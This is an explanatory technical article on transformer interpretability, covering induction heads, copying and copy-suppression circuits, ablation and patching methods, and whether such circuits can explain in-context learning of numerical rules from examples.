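# Induction heads, copy circuits and the problem of learning numerical rules from examples

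## Transformers, in-context learning and regression from examples

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. When the current word has occurred earlier in the passage, the induction head finds that occurrence and raises the probability of whatever came after it. For example, given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely to come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explained how induction heads work in two-layer transformers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that they might account for most of what large language models learn from their prompts.

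Numerical rules are a hard case for that proposal. Someone who sees that 1 goes with 5, 2 with 7 and 4 with 11 can work out the rule y = 2x + 3 and say that 6 goes with 15. The number 15 does not appear in the examples, so it can't be copied from them.

### Inside a transformer

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or one or more digits. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer then adds its output to this vector instead of replacing it. Elhage and colleagues call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added, so researchers can split it into the contributions of single components.

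A standard layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for multi-layer perceptron). The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and they are the only components that move information between positions. For the current position, a head computes a score s for each position up to and including that one. A function called softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, so that position j receives the weight

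wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ).

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights are never negative and always sum to one. The head computes a vector from each position it attends to, averages these vectors using the weights, applies a linear map to the average, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The part of the head called the QK circuit sets the weights, and the part called the OV circuit determines what the head adds to the residual stream from the positions it attends to.

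An MLP layer applies the same nonlinear function to each position separately, so it moves no information between positions. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that MLP layers usually transform features and retrieve facts. MLP layers are much harder to interpret than attention layers. Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis and called this a major weakness, so the most complete account of an induction head comes from networks without MLP layers, which every full-sized language model has.

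After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is large when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. The weights stay fixed after training, so anything the model learns from a prompt must be contained in the vectors it computes while reading.

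### Circuits and how researchers test them

Elhage and colleagues compare their project to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hope to recover circuits. A circuit is a subset of the model's components, and the connections between them, that produces a given behaviour. To establish one, researchers have to say what each part computes and show that the behaviour depends on those parts. They test this dependence by intervening on the model as it runs.

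The simpler intervention is ablation, in which researchers replace a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and see how the model's performance changes. If the model now fails at a task, the task needed something the component supplied, but that may be something quite general. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Ablating a component can disrupt this completion because the component registers that the text is English, that the sentence states a fact, or that the landmark is the Colosseum.

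Patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the output of one component, and inserts it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" shows that the component carries information about the landmark. To study a numerical rule the same way, one could save a head's output on examples of y = 2x + 4 and insert it into a run on examples of y = 2x + 3. If the answer for x = 6 moved from 15 to 16, that would be evidence that the head carries something about the added constant.

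Patching activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while patching from clean to corrupted tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If either of two heads can do a job alone, restoring one repairs the behaviour, but knocking out one does nothing because the other still works. If the job needs both heads, knocking out either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not repair it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) formally derives, for an idealised model, the redundant case in which each component suffices to flip a decision but no single one is necessary.

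Real models contain such redundancy. Some heads are inactive until another head is ablated, then perform part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this replacement made up about 70% of the lost effect. A harmless ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part. A successful patch does not show that the patched components are the only mechanism, since other routes through the network may work equally well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises describing such components as "the" mechanism. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance.

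### Two meanings of in-context learning

In-context learning usually means that a model infers a task from its prompt and performs it without any change to its weights. For example, a prompt might contain a few English words with their French translations, followed by a new English word, and the model gives its French translation. Researchers measure success by accuracy on the task.

Some authors also use "in-context learning" more loosely, to mean the fall in loss over the course of a text. Later tokens are easier to predict because the model has more context. Olsson and colleagues discuss both senses and choose the looser one because it does not depend on anyone's selection of tasks. Their score is the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts, so a more negative number means more learning. They concede that this score does not isolate specific behaviours.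 More recently, *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) equates in-context learning with loss reduction that depends on context.

The loss measure and the ability to learn tasks from examples can vary separately. A long article repeats names, phrases and technical terms, so a head that only copies will make later tokens easier to predict without having learned any task. Lists of translation pairs are rare in text, so skill at completing them barely affects average loss. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this by ablating heads in 12 language models. Accuracy on tasks with ten examples depended mainly on heads that carry a representation of the task, while the loss measure depended more on induction heads in all but the smaller models. They recommend calling the loss measure "token-loss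 difference" to distinguish it from task learning.

Much of the argument over induction heads depends on this distinction. An experiment may show convincingly that they drive the fall in loss over a long text but provide little evidence about how a model gets from three pairs of numbers to a fourth. Learning a numerical rule is in-context learning in the task sense. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022), which started much of the research on learning such rules, sets the looser usage aside in a footnote.

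### A numerical rule in a prompt

In-context regression is the prediction of a numerical output for a new input from example pairs in the prompt. With the rule y = 2x + 3, a prompt might read:

> 1 → 5
> 2 → 7
> 4 → 11
> 6 →

The correct completion is 15. The prompt doesn't state the rule or even that the rule is linear. If it is linear, two pairs are enough to determine it, and the third can be used to check it.

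Researchers have studied this task in two kinds of model, and the difference between them is easy to underestimate. Garg and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on regression alone, with no text. A learned linear map fed each number, or vector of numbers, into the network as real values, and another linear map turned the final vector into a single real number, the prediction. Training minimised squared error. Such a model processes 6 as a quantity from the start, and its prediction of 14.9 is almost right when the correct answer is 15.

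A language model receives text split into tokens and answers by choosing tokens. Its training loss depends only on the probability it gave to the correct token, so if the target is the single token "15", probability assigned to "14" raises the loss exactly as much as the same probability assigned to "85". The model can therefore learn that 14 is close to 15 only from the text it is trained on.

Tokenisation also differs between models. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) reports that Llama 3, Pythia and OLMo 2 treat a number such as 578 as one token, whereas Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 split it into 5, 7 and 8. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) adds that the newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight models have a separate token for every number of up to three digits. A model with whole-number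 tokens must produce the whole answer in one pass through the network, while a model that writes digits can produce one per pass, appending each to the text before the next.

To separate the effects of input and output number formats, Baeumel and colleagues trained small transformers on three-digit addition with all four combinations of digits or whole numbers in the question and answer. Models learned quickly and reliably only when they answered in digits, regardless of how the question was written. Some models still learned to answer in whole numbers. Among the five best checkpoints of each type, those that read digits and answered in whole numbers got 98.9% of sums right, against 85.3% for those that used whole numbers throughout, so the input format may matter more than the training curves suggest.

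The team also trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read information from the residual stream, at the equals sign. In the whole-number models, the probes could recover all three digits of the answer by the last layer, but in the digit models they recovered only the next digit. The digit models wrote the units digit first, which lets addition proceed without looking ahead. When the team switched to ordinary notation, with the most significant digit first, traces of the later digits appeared, because a carry can change the leading digit. To answer 15, a digit-by-digit model must likewise establish that the result lies between 10 and 19 before it writes "1". A researcher who patches a head just before the answer is therefore intervening on a different computation in Llama 3 than in Qwen 2, even when both models print the same number.

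Language models can nevertheless do regression on numbers in text. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen-3 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters up to 49 noisy examples of randomly generated functions. The models' errors fell well below those expected from repeating the output of the nearest example. With more examples, their errors approached those of Gaussian-process regression, a statistical method that was given the family the functions came from. Copying the nearest answer therefore cannot fully explain the results, but averaging over several nearby examples could. The noise had the same variance as the functions, and under those conditions averaging alone is much more accurate than using a single neighbour.

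### The rival accounts

The circuit that completes repeated text might also explain how a model learns a numerical rule. Olsson and colleagues left this possibility open. They suggested that induction heads in large models might match tokens approximately as well as literally, so that when a token is merely similar to an earlier one, the model predicts a continuation similar to the earlier continuation.

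The account closest to that suggestion is matching and averaging, in which the model compares the new input with the example inputs and averages the example outputs, giving more weight to closer matches. Statisticians call such a predictor a kernel smoother, and *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) interprets attention in language models this way.

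Another account is that the network contains a regression algorithm, which fits something equivalent to the coefficients 2 and 3 and applies them to the new input. This view grew out of work by Garg and colleagues, whose models came close to least squares, the linear fit that minimises squared error on the examples.

In the remaining account, certain heads extract the function from the examples and carry it to the position where the model predicts the answer. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes such heads in language models as working like induction heads, except that they carry a transformation such as "add one" instead of a copied token.

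*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents a theorem that transformers can approximate a wide range of learning rules, including nearest-neighbour prediction, a few steps of gradient descent, and ridge regression (a relative of least squares). Theory alone cannot determine which rule a trained model uses, so this has to be tested by experiment. The answer may differ between networks trained on real-valued vectors and networks trained on text.

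## How an induction head copies a token

In a small enough model, researchers can trace an induction head down to its weight matrices and check that the matrices work as described. Elhage and colleagues did this for transformers with one and two attention layers and no MLP layers, ignoring layer normalisation, which rescales vectors before each layer processes them. Larger models contain other copying circuits with the same parts, and each account of numerical learning either extends the induction head's mechanism or replaces it.

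### What a single head computes

Let xⱼ be the residual stream at position j, and let Aᵢⱼ be the attention weight that position i gives to position j. The head adds this vector to the residual stream at position i:

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

W_OV is the product of two learned matrices. One compresses the residual stream into a much shorter vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers, and the other expands the result back to full length. W_OV is the same at every position.

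The attention weights come from a softmax over the scores

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

W_QK is also the product of two learned matrices. One turns the residual stream at the current position into a query vector, and the other turns the residual stream at position j into a key vector. The score is the dot product of the query and key, so it is high when they point in similar directions.

This form separates where a head attends from what it writes. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this by imagining running the same model twice, recording all the attention weights in the first run and holding them fixed in the second. In the second run, the logits of an attention-only model are a linear function of the input tokens, so all of the model's nonlinearity comes from how it chooses where to attend.

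In a one-layer model, the head reads token vectors that no earlier layer has changed. If W_E is the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and W_U the matrix that turns final vectors into logits, two products describe the whole head:

QK circuit: W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E

OV circuit: W_U W_OV W_E

The QK and OV circuits are each a matrix with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry in the QK circuit gives the attention score between a current token and an earlier token. An entry in the OV circuit gives the amount by which attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each matrix has 2.5 billion entries, which is too many to read through, but a researcher can look up what the head does with any particular tokens.

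### What one layer can do

The logits of a one-layer attention-only model are a sum of separate terms. One term, W_U W_E, depends only on the current token, so it can only capture which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head adds a term that involves an earlier token, the current token and the next one, a pattern Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram. For example, if "keep" occurred earlier and the current token is "in", a head can raise the probability of "mind".

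A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits found that most heads in its one-layer models used much of their capacity for a crude form of copying. The OV circuit raised the logit of whatever token the head attended to, and the QK circuit limited attention to tokens that could plausibly come next. Some of these heads could also copy a word that was split into different tokens when it had no space before it. For example, " Ralph" is often a single token, but "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". The head attends from "R" back to " Ralph" and raises the logit of "alph".

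A head that raises the probability of correct skip-trigrams can also raise the probability of incorrect ones. Suppose a head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. When it attends to "keep", its OV circuit adds the same amounts to the logits of "mind" and "bay" whether the current token is "in" or "at", so it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the weights.

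The same restriction rules out induction in a one-layer model. In the sequence A B C A, an induction head has to attend from the last A to B because B came after the earlier A. But in a one-layer model, the attention score depends only on the two tokens and perhaps their positions, so B gets the same score whether the token before it was A or something else. The model can learn from its training text that B often follows A, but this doesn't help with a pairing that first appears in the prompt.

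Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They gave each head a trainable number that controls how much each position's key is blended with the previous position's key, giving a single layer the missing information. One-layer models with this change developed the sharp improvement on later tokens that ordinary one-layer models lack.

### How two heads work together

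In an ordinary transformer, a previous-token head in an earlier layer supplies the missing information. At each position, this head attends to the position immediately before, and its OV circuit copies that token's identity into directions of the residual stream that the current token's own vector does not occupy. After this layer, the residual stream at B in the sequence A B C A encodes both the current token, B, and the previous token, A.

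The induction head sits in a later layer and forms its query from the current token and its keys from the previous-token head's output. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because one head's output enters another head's keys. In Q-composition the output enters the queries, and in V-composition it enters the vectors that the later head moves.

The effect of K-composition is visible in the formula for the score. Let eᵢ be the original token vector at position i, and let W_prev be the OV matrix of the previous-token head. If that head attends only to the previous position, the induction head's score contains the term

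eᵢᵀ W_QK W_prev eⱼ₋₁

This term compares the current token with the token before position j. If training has made the product of the two matrices large for identical tokens and small for different ones, the term tests whether the two tokens are the same. The token at position j matters only after this test, when the induction head's OV circuit reads it and raises its logit.

If no earlier token matches, the head attends mainly to the first position, where Elhage and colleagues' models had a special start token. The vector the head moves from there is small, so it adds almost nothing to the prediction.

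To find which heads worked together, the team multiplied the weight matrices of first-layer and second-layer heads and measured the size of the products. Their original diagram showed the induction heads reading from a single previous-token head. After they corrected a bug in the code, that head was as important as before, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. So even a two-layer model learned a somewhat more complicated circuit than the minimal one. Ablating V-composition made little difference to the loss.

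Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second mechanism for the same behaviour in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends from the current A to the previous A and copies the previous A's position rather than its identity. The induction head then uses Q-composition to shift that position forward by one and attends to the token there. *Induction heads—illustrated*, an online walkthrough of both mechanisms, notes that this one seems to form less easily. It also requires a model that stores positions in the residual stream, which many models do not. A head's behaviour on repeated text is therefore not enough to identify the circuit that produces it.

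### A worked example

Suppose the sequence is A B C A, preceded by a start token, and only A, B and C can come next. Suppose also that the previous-token head attends only to the previous token, and that the induction head gives a score of 6 to any position whose previous token matches the current one, 3 to the start token as a default, and 0 to everything else. From the last A, the induction head then attends as follows.

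| Position | Token | Token before it | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | none | 3 | 0.047 |
| 1 | A | start | 0 | 0.002 |
| 2 | B | A | 6 | 0.946 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.002 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.002 |

The weight on B is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e³ + 3), or 0.946. Suppose the OV circuit adds 5 to a token's logit when that token receives all the attention, and adds nothing for the start token. The head then adds 5 × 0.946 = 4.73 to the logit of B. Suppose also that the rest of the model gives C a higher logit than B, because C usually follows A in the training text.

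| Next token | Logit from the rest of the model | Added by the head | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| B | 0 | 4.73 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| C | 1 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.02 |

One earlier occurrence of the pair has outweighed what the model learned in training. The circuit isn't specific to B, so if B and C changed places in the prompt, the same weights would make C more likely instead.

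The head can also combine several matches. In A B A C A, two positions follow an A, so each gets an attention weight of about 0.49, and the head adds about 2.4 to the logits of both B and C. If B had followed A three times and C once, B would get about three-quarters of the attention. The head's output therefore reflects how often each token has followed the current one so far. The head would add nothing to the logit of a token D that is absent from the prompt.

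### How researchers identify induction heads

Tracing weights this way is much harder in models with many layers and MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour. They use sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help, so a head that only attends to plausible next words will fail.

The prefix-matching score measures where the head attends. The model reads 25 random tokens repeated four times, and the score is the average attention from each token to the positions just after its earlier copies. In the worked example, this corresponds to the 0.946 on B. The copying score measures what the head writes. It is the attended token's share of the logits that the head raises above their average, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. An induction head needs high values on both, but the scores form a continuum, so any cut-off is a judgement.

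Three heads from a 13-billion-parameter model show how much the scores can vary. One that copies text literally scored 0.89 for copying and 0.75 for prefix matching. A head that helps with translation scored 0.20 and 0.85, and one that matches abstract patterns scored 0.69 and 0.94. The translation head attends to the right word in the other language but does not always directly make the correct translation more likely. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further. The copying score measures only part of such a head's effect.

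For small models, Elhage and colleagues devised a test for copying that uses only the weights. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In an OV circuit, an eigenvector is a weighted mixture of tokens. If its eigenvalue is positive, attending to that mixture raises the logits of the same mixture, which is a kind of copying. Random matrices tend to have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a large majority of positive ones is unlikely to be chance. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads.

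In the two-layer model, the team applied the test to the OV circuit and the part of the QK circuit that compares the current token with the token before each earlier position. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both. The team had first noticed these heads for their large K-composition, which does not guarantee positive eigenvalues, so this was a real test of the theory.

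The test can mislead, however, because eigenvectors need not be at right angles to one another. Consider an OV circuit for two tokens:

| | Attend to A | Attend to B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in logit of A | −1 | −3 |
| Change in logit of B | 2 | 4 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to A lowers A's own logit. The sum of the eigenvalues always equals the sum of the diagonal entries, here −1 + 4 = 3. If the eigenvalues are positive, tokens therefore raise their own logits on average, but some tokens can still lower theirs. Elhage and colleagues treat the test as strong evidence of copying but not proof.

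None of these tests measures how much of a head's contribution the simple description captures, but Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured this in a replication published alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper. Scherlis replaced the attention scores in a two-layer model with idealised ones and compared the loss with that of a model without the head. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and the start token recovered about 65%, and also allowing matches on the last two tokens recovered another 10%. These rules left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unaccounted for, even in a model chosen for its simplicity.

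### How training builds the circuit

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied why gradient descent arrives at this circuit. Their model reads a list of items, each followed by its label, then reads one of the items again and has to give that item's label.

They first trained a standard attention-only transformer with two layers and one head per layer, and it learned the circuit that Elhage and colleagues describe. One simple pattern dominated each of the main weight products. In the first layer, each position attended to the one before it. The second layer matched the current token against the token that the first layer had retrieved, and the output layer predicted the token that the second layer had retrieved.

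Muşat and colleagues simplified the model for their mathematical analysis. They represented items and labels as random vectors of length D, and put each layer's output in its own slot instead of adding it to a shared residual stream. The simplified network has 28D² weights, or 114,688 when D is 64. They prove that training moves these weights within a space of 19 dimensions, whatever the value of D.

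The proof relies on symmetry. If the data have no preferred direction, rotating all the items leaves the distribution of training examples unchanged. The average gradient must then have the same symmetry, so each block of weights must have a very simple form, such as a multiple of the identity matrix. Nineteen numbers are enough to specify all the blocks. The theorem assumes that the weights start at zero and every update uses the average over all possible data. When the team trained the simplified model with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the weights had the predicted structure.

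Only three of the 19 numbers became large, and together they make up an induction head. The first makes each label attend to the item before it. The second makes the final item attend to the label whose preceding item matches. The third makes the model output the label it has attended to. When only these three numbers were allowed to change, training followed almost the same course and went slightly faster, so the other 16 were not needed as intermediate steps.

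The three parts emerge in the reverse of the order the finished circuit uses them. Before training, attention is spread evenly, so each layer retrieves an average of everything in the context. With N pairs, this average contains the correct label at a strength of about 1/N, so copying this average to the output slightly reduces the error. The output step therefore emerges first, after a time proportional to N. The matching step emerges next. It depends on the weak signal about each item that the untrained first layer passes to the item's label, so its gradient is proportional to 1/N² and it takes a time proportional to N². Once matching and output work, attention to the previous item follows quickly. The total time grows with N², so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples the training time.

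This timing result needs stronger assumptions than the 19-dimensional one. Only the three numbers may change, all the vectors must be at right angles to one another, and the final item must come from the last pair. In real text, unlike in the task, words tend to recur in clusters. Muşat and colleagues suggest that clustering shortens the effective context and so makes induction heads form faster, but they leave this for future work.

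Muşat and colleagues' simplified model, like the regression models of Garg and colleagues, takes real-valued vectors as input and is trained to minimise squared error. It learned to copy because its labels had no relation to their items, so there was no rule to find. Numerical inputs and a numerical loss are therefore not enough to make a transformer learn regression.

### Matching more than one token

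A single matching token is often weak evidence of what comes next. After "A B C … D B E … A B", an induction head that matches only B will split its attention between C and E, while a head that matches both A and B will attend to C alone.

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, found heads of this kind and called them n-gram heads (an n-gram is a run of n tokens). They generated small artificial languages from random finite automata, machines that move between a few states and emit a symbol at each step. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one language that the model had never seen in training, and the model had to predict which symbols could come next.

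In an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 both attended to the previous token. Together, they gave each position information about the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 then attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the latest two-token sequence. This is the induction circuit with one more previous-token head.

An ideal learner would work out the hidden state of the automaton, but the layer 5 head favoured tokens that came after the same two symbols, whether or not they came from the same state. A larger, 12-layer transformer also seemed to rely on short matches. Total variation distance is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap. By this measure, the transformer's predictions were 0.36 from the true probabilities but only 0.16 from those of a small network that was given only how often each symbol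 had occurred in the prompt, overall and after the last one or two symbols. Transformers that differed only in their random starting point were 0.11 apart. A model can thus appear to have learned a language from examples when most of its predictions follow from counting short matches. Simple counts did not fully explain the predictions, since the best-fitting network also had to learn how to weigh the counts against one another.

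Akyürek and colleagues then built the mechanism into language models. They replaced two standard layers of a 340-million-parameter transformer with heads whose attention was fixed in advance to match the last one, two or three tokens. These heads learned only what to write, and the total number of parameters stayed the same. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, fell 6.7% on ordinary web text, from 16.96 to 15.82. In another architecture, using all three match lengths helped about four times as much as matching only single tokens. Because the attention of these heads was fixed, the experiment shows that exact matching helps predict real text, but not how much exact matching an unmodified language model does.

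### Moving names

Some copying circuits select a token by its role in a sentence instead of by what came before it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) analyses how GPT-2 small completes sentences that mention one person once and another twice, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model assigned a higher probability to the correct name, here "Mary", than to the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. An ordinary induction head would not produce this answer, because the current token is "to" and the earlier "to" was followed by "the".

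The circuit they found contains 26 heads, which together find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and output a signal that the name is repeated. At the end of the sentence, other heads read this signal and pass it into the queries of the name-mover heads, which reduces their attention to "John". Wang and colleagues call these intermediate heads S-inhibition heads, where S is the repeated subject. The name-mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. This is an example of Q-composition, because the output of the S-inhibition heads changes where the name-mover heads attend.

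Wang and colleagues tested the copying step separately from the attention. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix, and converted the result into logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for each of the three name-mover heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Induction heads also appear in this circuit, but in an unusual role. At the second "John", they attend to "went", the word after the first "John", just as they would in repeated text. The circuit uses the existence and position of the match, but not the prediction that "went" will come next. A head that passes the tests for induction may therefore contribute to a task in some way other than copying the next token. This makes it harder to infer the head's role in numerical tasks from its behaviour on random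 text.

The circuit is good evidence that attention heads can carry out an algorithm with several steps. Each head does little more than select positions and move a vector, but its output can change which positions a later head selects. Heads combined in this way can perform comparison, exclusion and copying. It is less clear how much attention does by itself. Wang and colleagues studied only the attention heads in detail. The model could still do the task when they removed almost any one MLP layer, but it failed when they removed every MLP layer after the first. Their circuit also failed the most demanding tests of completeness.

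### Suppressing copies

Two heads in the same circuit, called negative name-mover heads, work against the right answer. They attend to names as the name-movers do, but lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the OV matrix, these heads had a copying score of 98%, against 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads protect the model from large losses when it makes confident mistakes.

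Other researchers have since studied the behaviour more widely under the name copy suppression. As Dahiya and Blondin (2026) explain in *Copying Before Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues showed in 2024 that some heads reduce support for tokens that earlier components have promoted. Dahiya and Blondin studied when copying and suppression develop, using the same naming task on checkpoints from the training of Pythia, a family of openly available language models.

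Early in training, the Pythia models did worse than chance. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the correct name above the repeated one only 31.7% of the time. Its general language-model loss fell steadily throughout this period, so the usual measure of progress did not reveal the problem. The same dip occurred in nine further training runs with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights.

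Dahiya and Blondin traced much of the error to heads that copied the repeated name. They replaced the output of these heads with its average over prompts in which no name was repeated, which shifted predictions towards the correct name in all the models they tested. To check that the heads copied names, they substituted the other name only in the information that the heads read at the first mention of the repeated name. The heads' effect on the prediction shifted towards the substitute.

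The head that does most to suppress the repeated name in the finished 160-million-parameter model was almost inactive during the dip. At the end of the sentence, it gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the name. That share rose to 85% a thousand steps later and 93% by the end of training. When Dahiya and Blondin put the finished head's weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged, accuracy rose to 68.7%. Measured by the difference between the two names' logits, the transplant closed 35% of the gap between the early and finished models, compared with 68% in the 410-million-parameter model and 41% in the one-billion-parameter model.

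The suppressing head explains only part of the recovery. Without it, the finished 160-million-parameter model still chose the right name 78% of the time, and the billion-parameter model 99%. Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying develops first. They suggest that a model may have little use for suppression until it has a copying circuit to correct, or that the order may come from the training data. Experiments that change the data could test the second explanation.

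## The case that induction heads explain in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, which copy earlier text, and less literal circuits that use the same mechanism might perform most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They used "in-context learning" in the looser sense, meaning that loss is lower for tokens later in the context. They studied 34 transformers, from one-layer networks to a 40-layer language model with 13 billion parameters, and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. They presented six lines of evidence and called the overall case preliminary and indirect.

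### Matching by similarity

The proposal depends on a looser kind of induction, which Olsson and colleagues call fuzzy. A literal induction head completes [A][B] … [A] with [B], while a fuzzy one completes [A*][B*] … [A] with [B], where A is similar to A* and B to B*. For example, A* and B* might be neighbouring words in an English sentence, and A and B the matching words in its French translation.

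The circuit that matches and copies identical tokens needs little change to work with similar ones. In a two-layer model, the vectors that an induction head compares hold little more than the identities of tokens, so only identical tokens match well. In a deeper model, earlier layers have added information about meaning and grammar, so the same comparison can give similar words a high score. The OV circuit can then copy a feature of the attended word, such as its meaning, and later layers can turn that feature into a token.

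Fuzzy induction could also explain how a model learns a task from examples. Suppose a prompt labels two favourable film reviews "good" and one unfavourable review "bad", then gives a new favourable review. A head might score each label by how similar the review before it is to the new one, giving 3 to each "good" label and 1 to the "bad" one. It would put 94% of its attention on the two "good" labels and copy "good". This is a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar cases and reuses their answers. Such methods generally improve with more data, so Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads must contribute something to in-context learning wherever they exist.

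"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports pattern-matching heads in a 13-billion-parameter model. One was tested on lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number showed whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At each colon, the head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type, compared with roughly 25% if its attention were spread evenly over the four types. It often skipped lines that shared a word with the current line but belonged to another type. The same head also copied random text, so it met the strict definition of an induction head.

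A few selected heads can show that fuzzy induction exists, but not how much of a model's in-context learning depends on it. The example also tests only half of the fuzzy rule, because the head matches lines by similarity but the correct label is an exact copy of an earlier one.

### A sudden change early in training

The broadest evidence comes from watching models train. Early on, the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 nats easier to predict than the 50th (a nat is the unit of loss calculated with natural logarithms). Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.

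Induction heads formed in the same period. Olsson and colleagues call this the phase change, by analogy with melting ice. It produced a visible bump in the overall loss curve, and it was the only period when improvement sped up instead of slowing down. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

The changes in individual predictions also looked like copying. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at predicting the last piece of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A general improvement in language modelling would not explain why this prediction got worse.

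*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers widely cite this coincidence as evidence that induction heads underlie in-context learning more broadly. Olsson and colleagues were more careful. They ruled out scheduled changes in the training settings as the cause, and saw the same change when they trained small models on a different dataset. But they noted that models might learn to combine layers in general at this point, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time. They also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, versus 200 of each small one, so the timing is less precise for large models.

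More than 75% of the final in-context learning score appears during the phase change, but this is not a reliable estimate of how much induction heads contribute. The mechanism can change even while the score stays constant. The 50th token becomes easier to predict as training continues, so a model may need new abilities to keep its loss on the 500th token 0.4 nats lower than its loss on the 50th.

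### Interventions on small models

To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues used the blended-key architecture described earlier, which lets even one-layer models improve on later tokens and should make induction heads form sooner in deeper models. Two-layer models with this architecture gained the improvement sooner. If induction heads were only one of several major mechanisms, part of the improvement might still have come at the usual time. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large rise in the score, but allow that bigger models may also use others.

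The strongest evidence comes from ablation. In small models without MLP layers, almost all of the in-context learning score depended on induction heads, from the phase change to the end of training. The two-layer case is especially convincing because the only other candidates are simple copying heads, and one-layer models have those without showing the same improvement in in-context learning.

Removing most other heads increased the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues explain that some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of language or by copying. When removing a head damages the general knowledge, copying contributes more, so later tokens gain more from context. A model's score can therefore improve because the model has become worse at predicting text in other ways.

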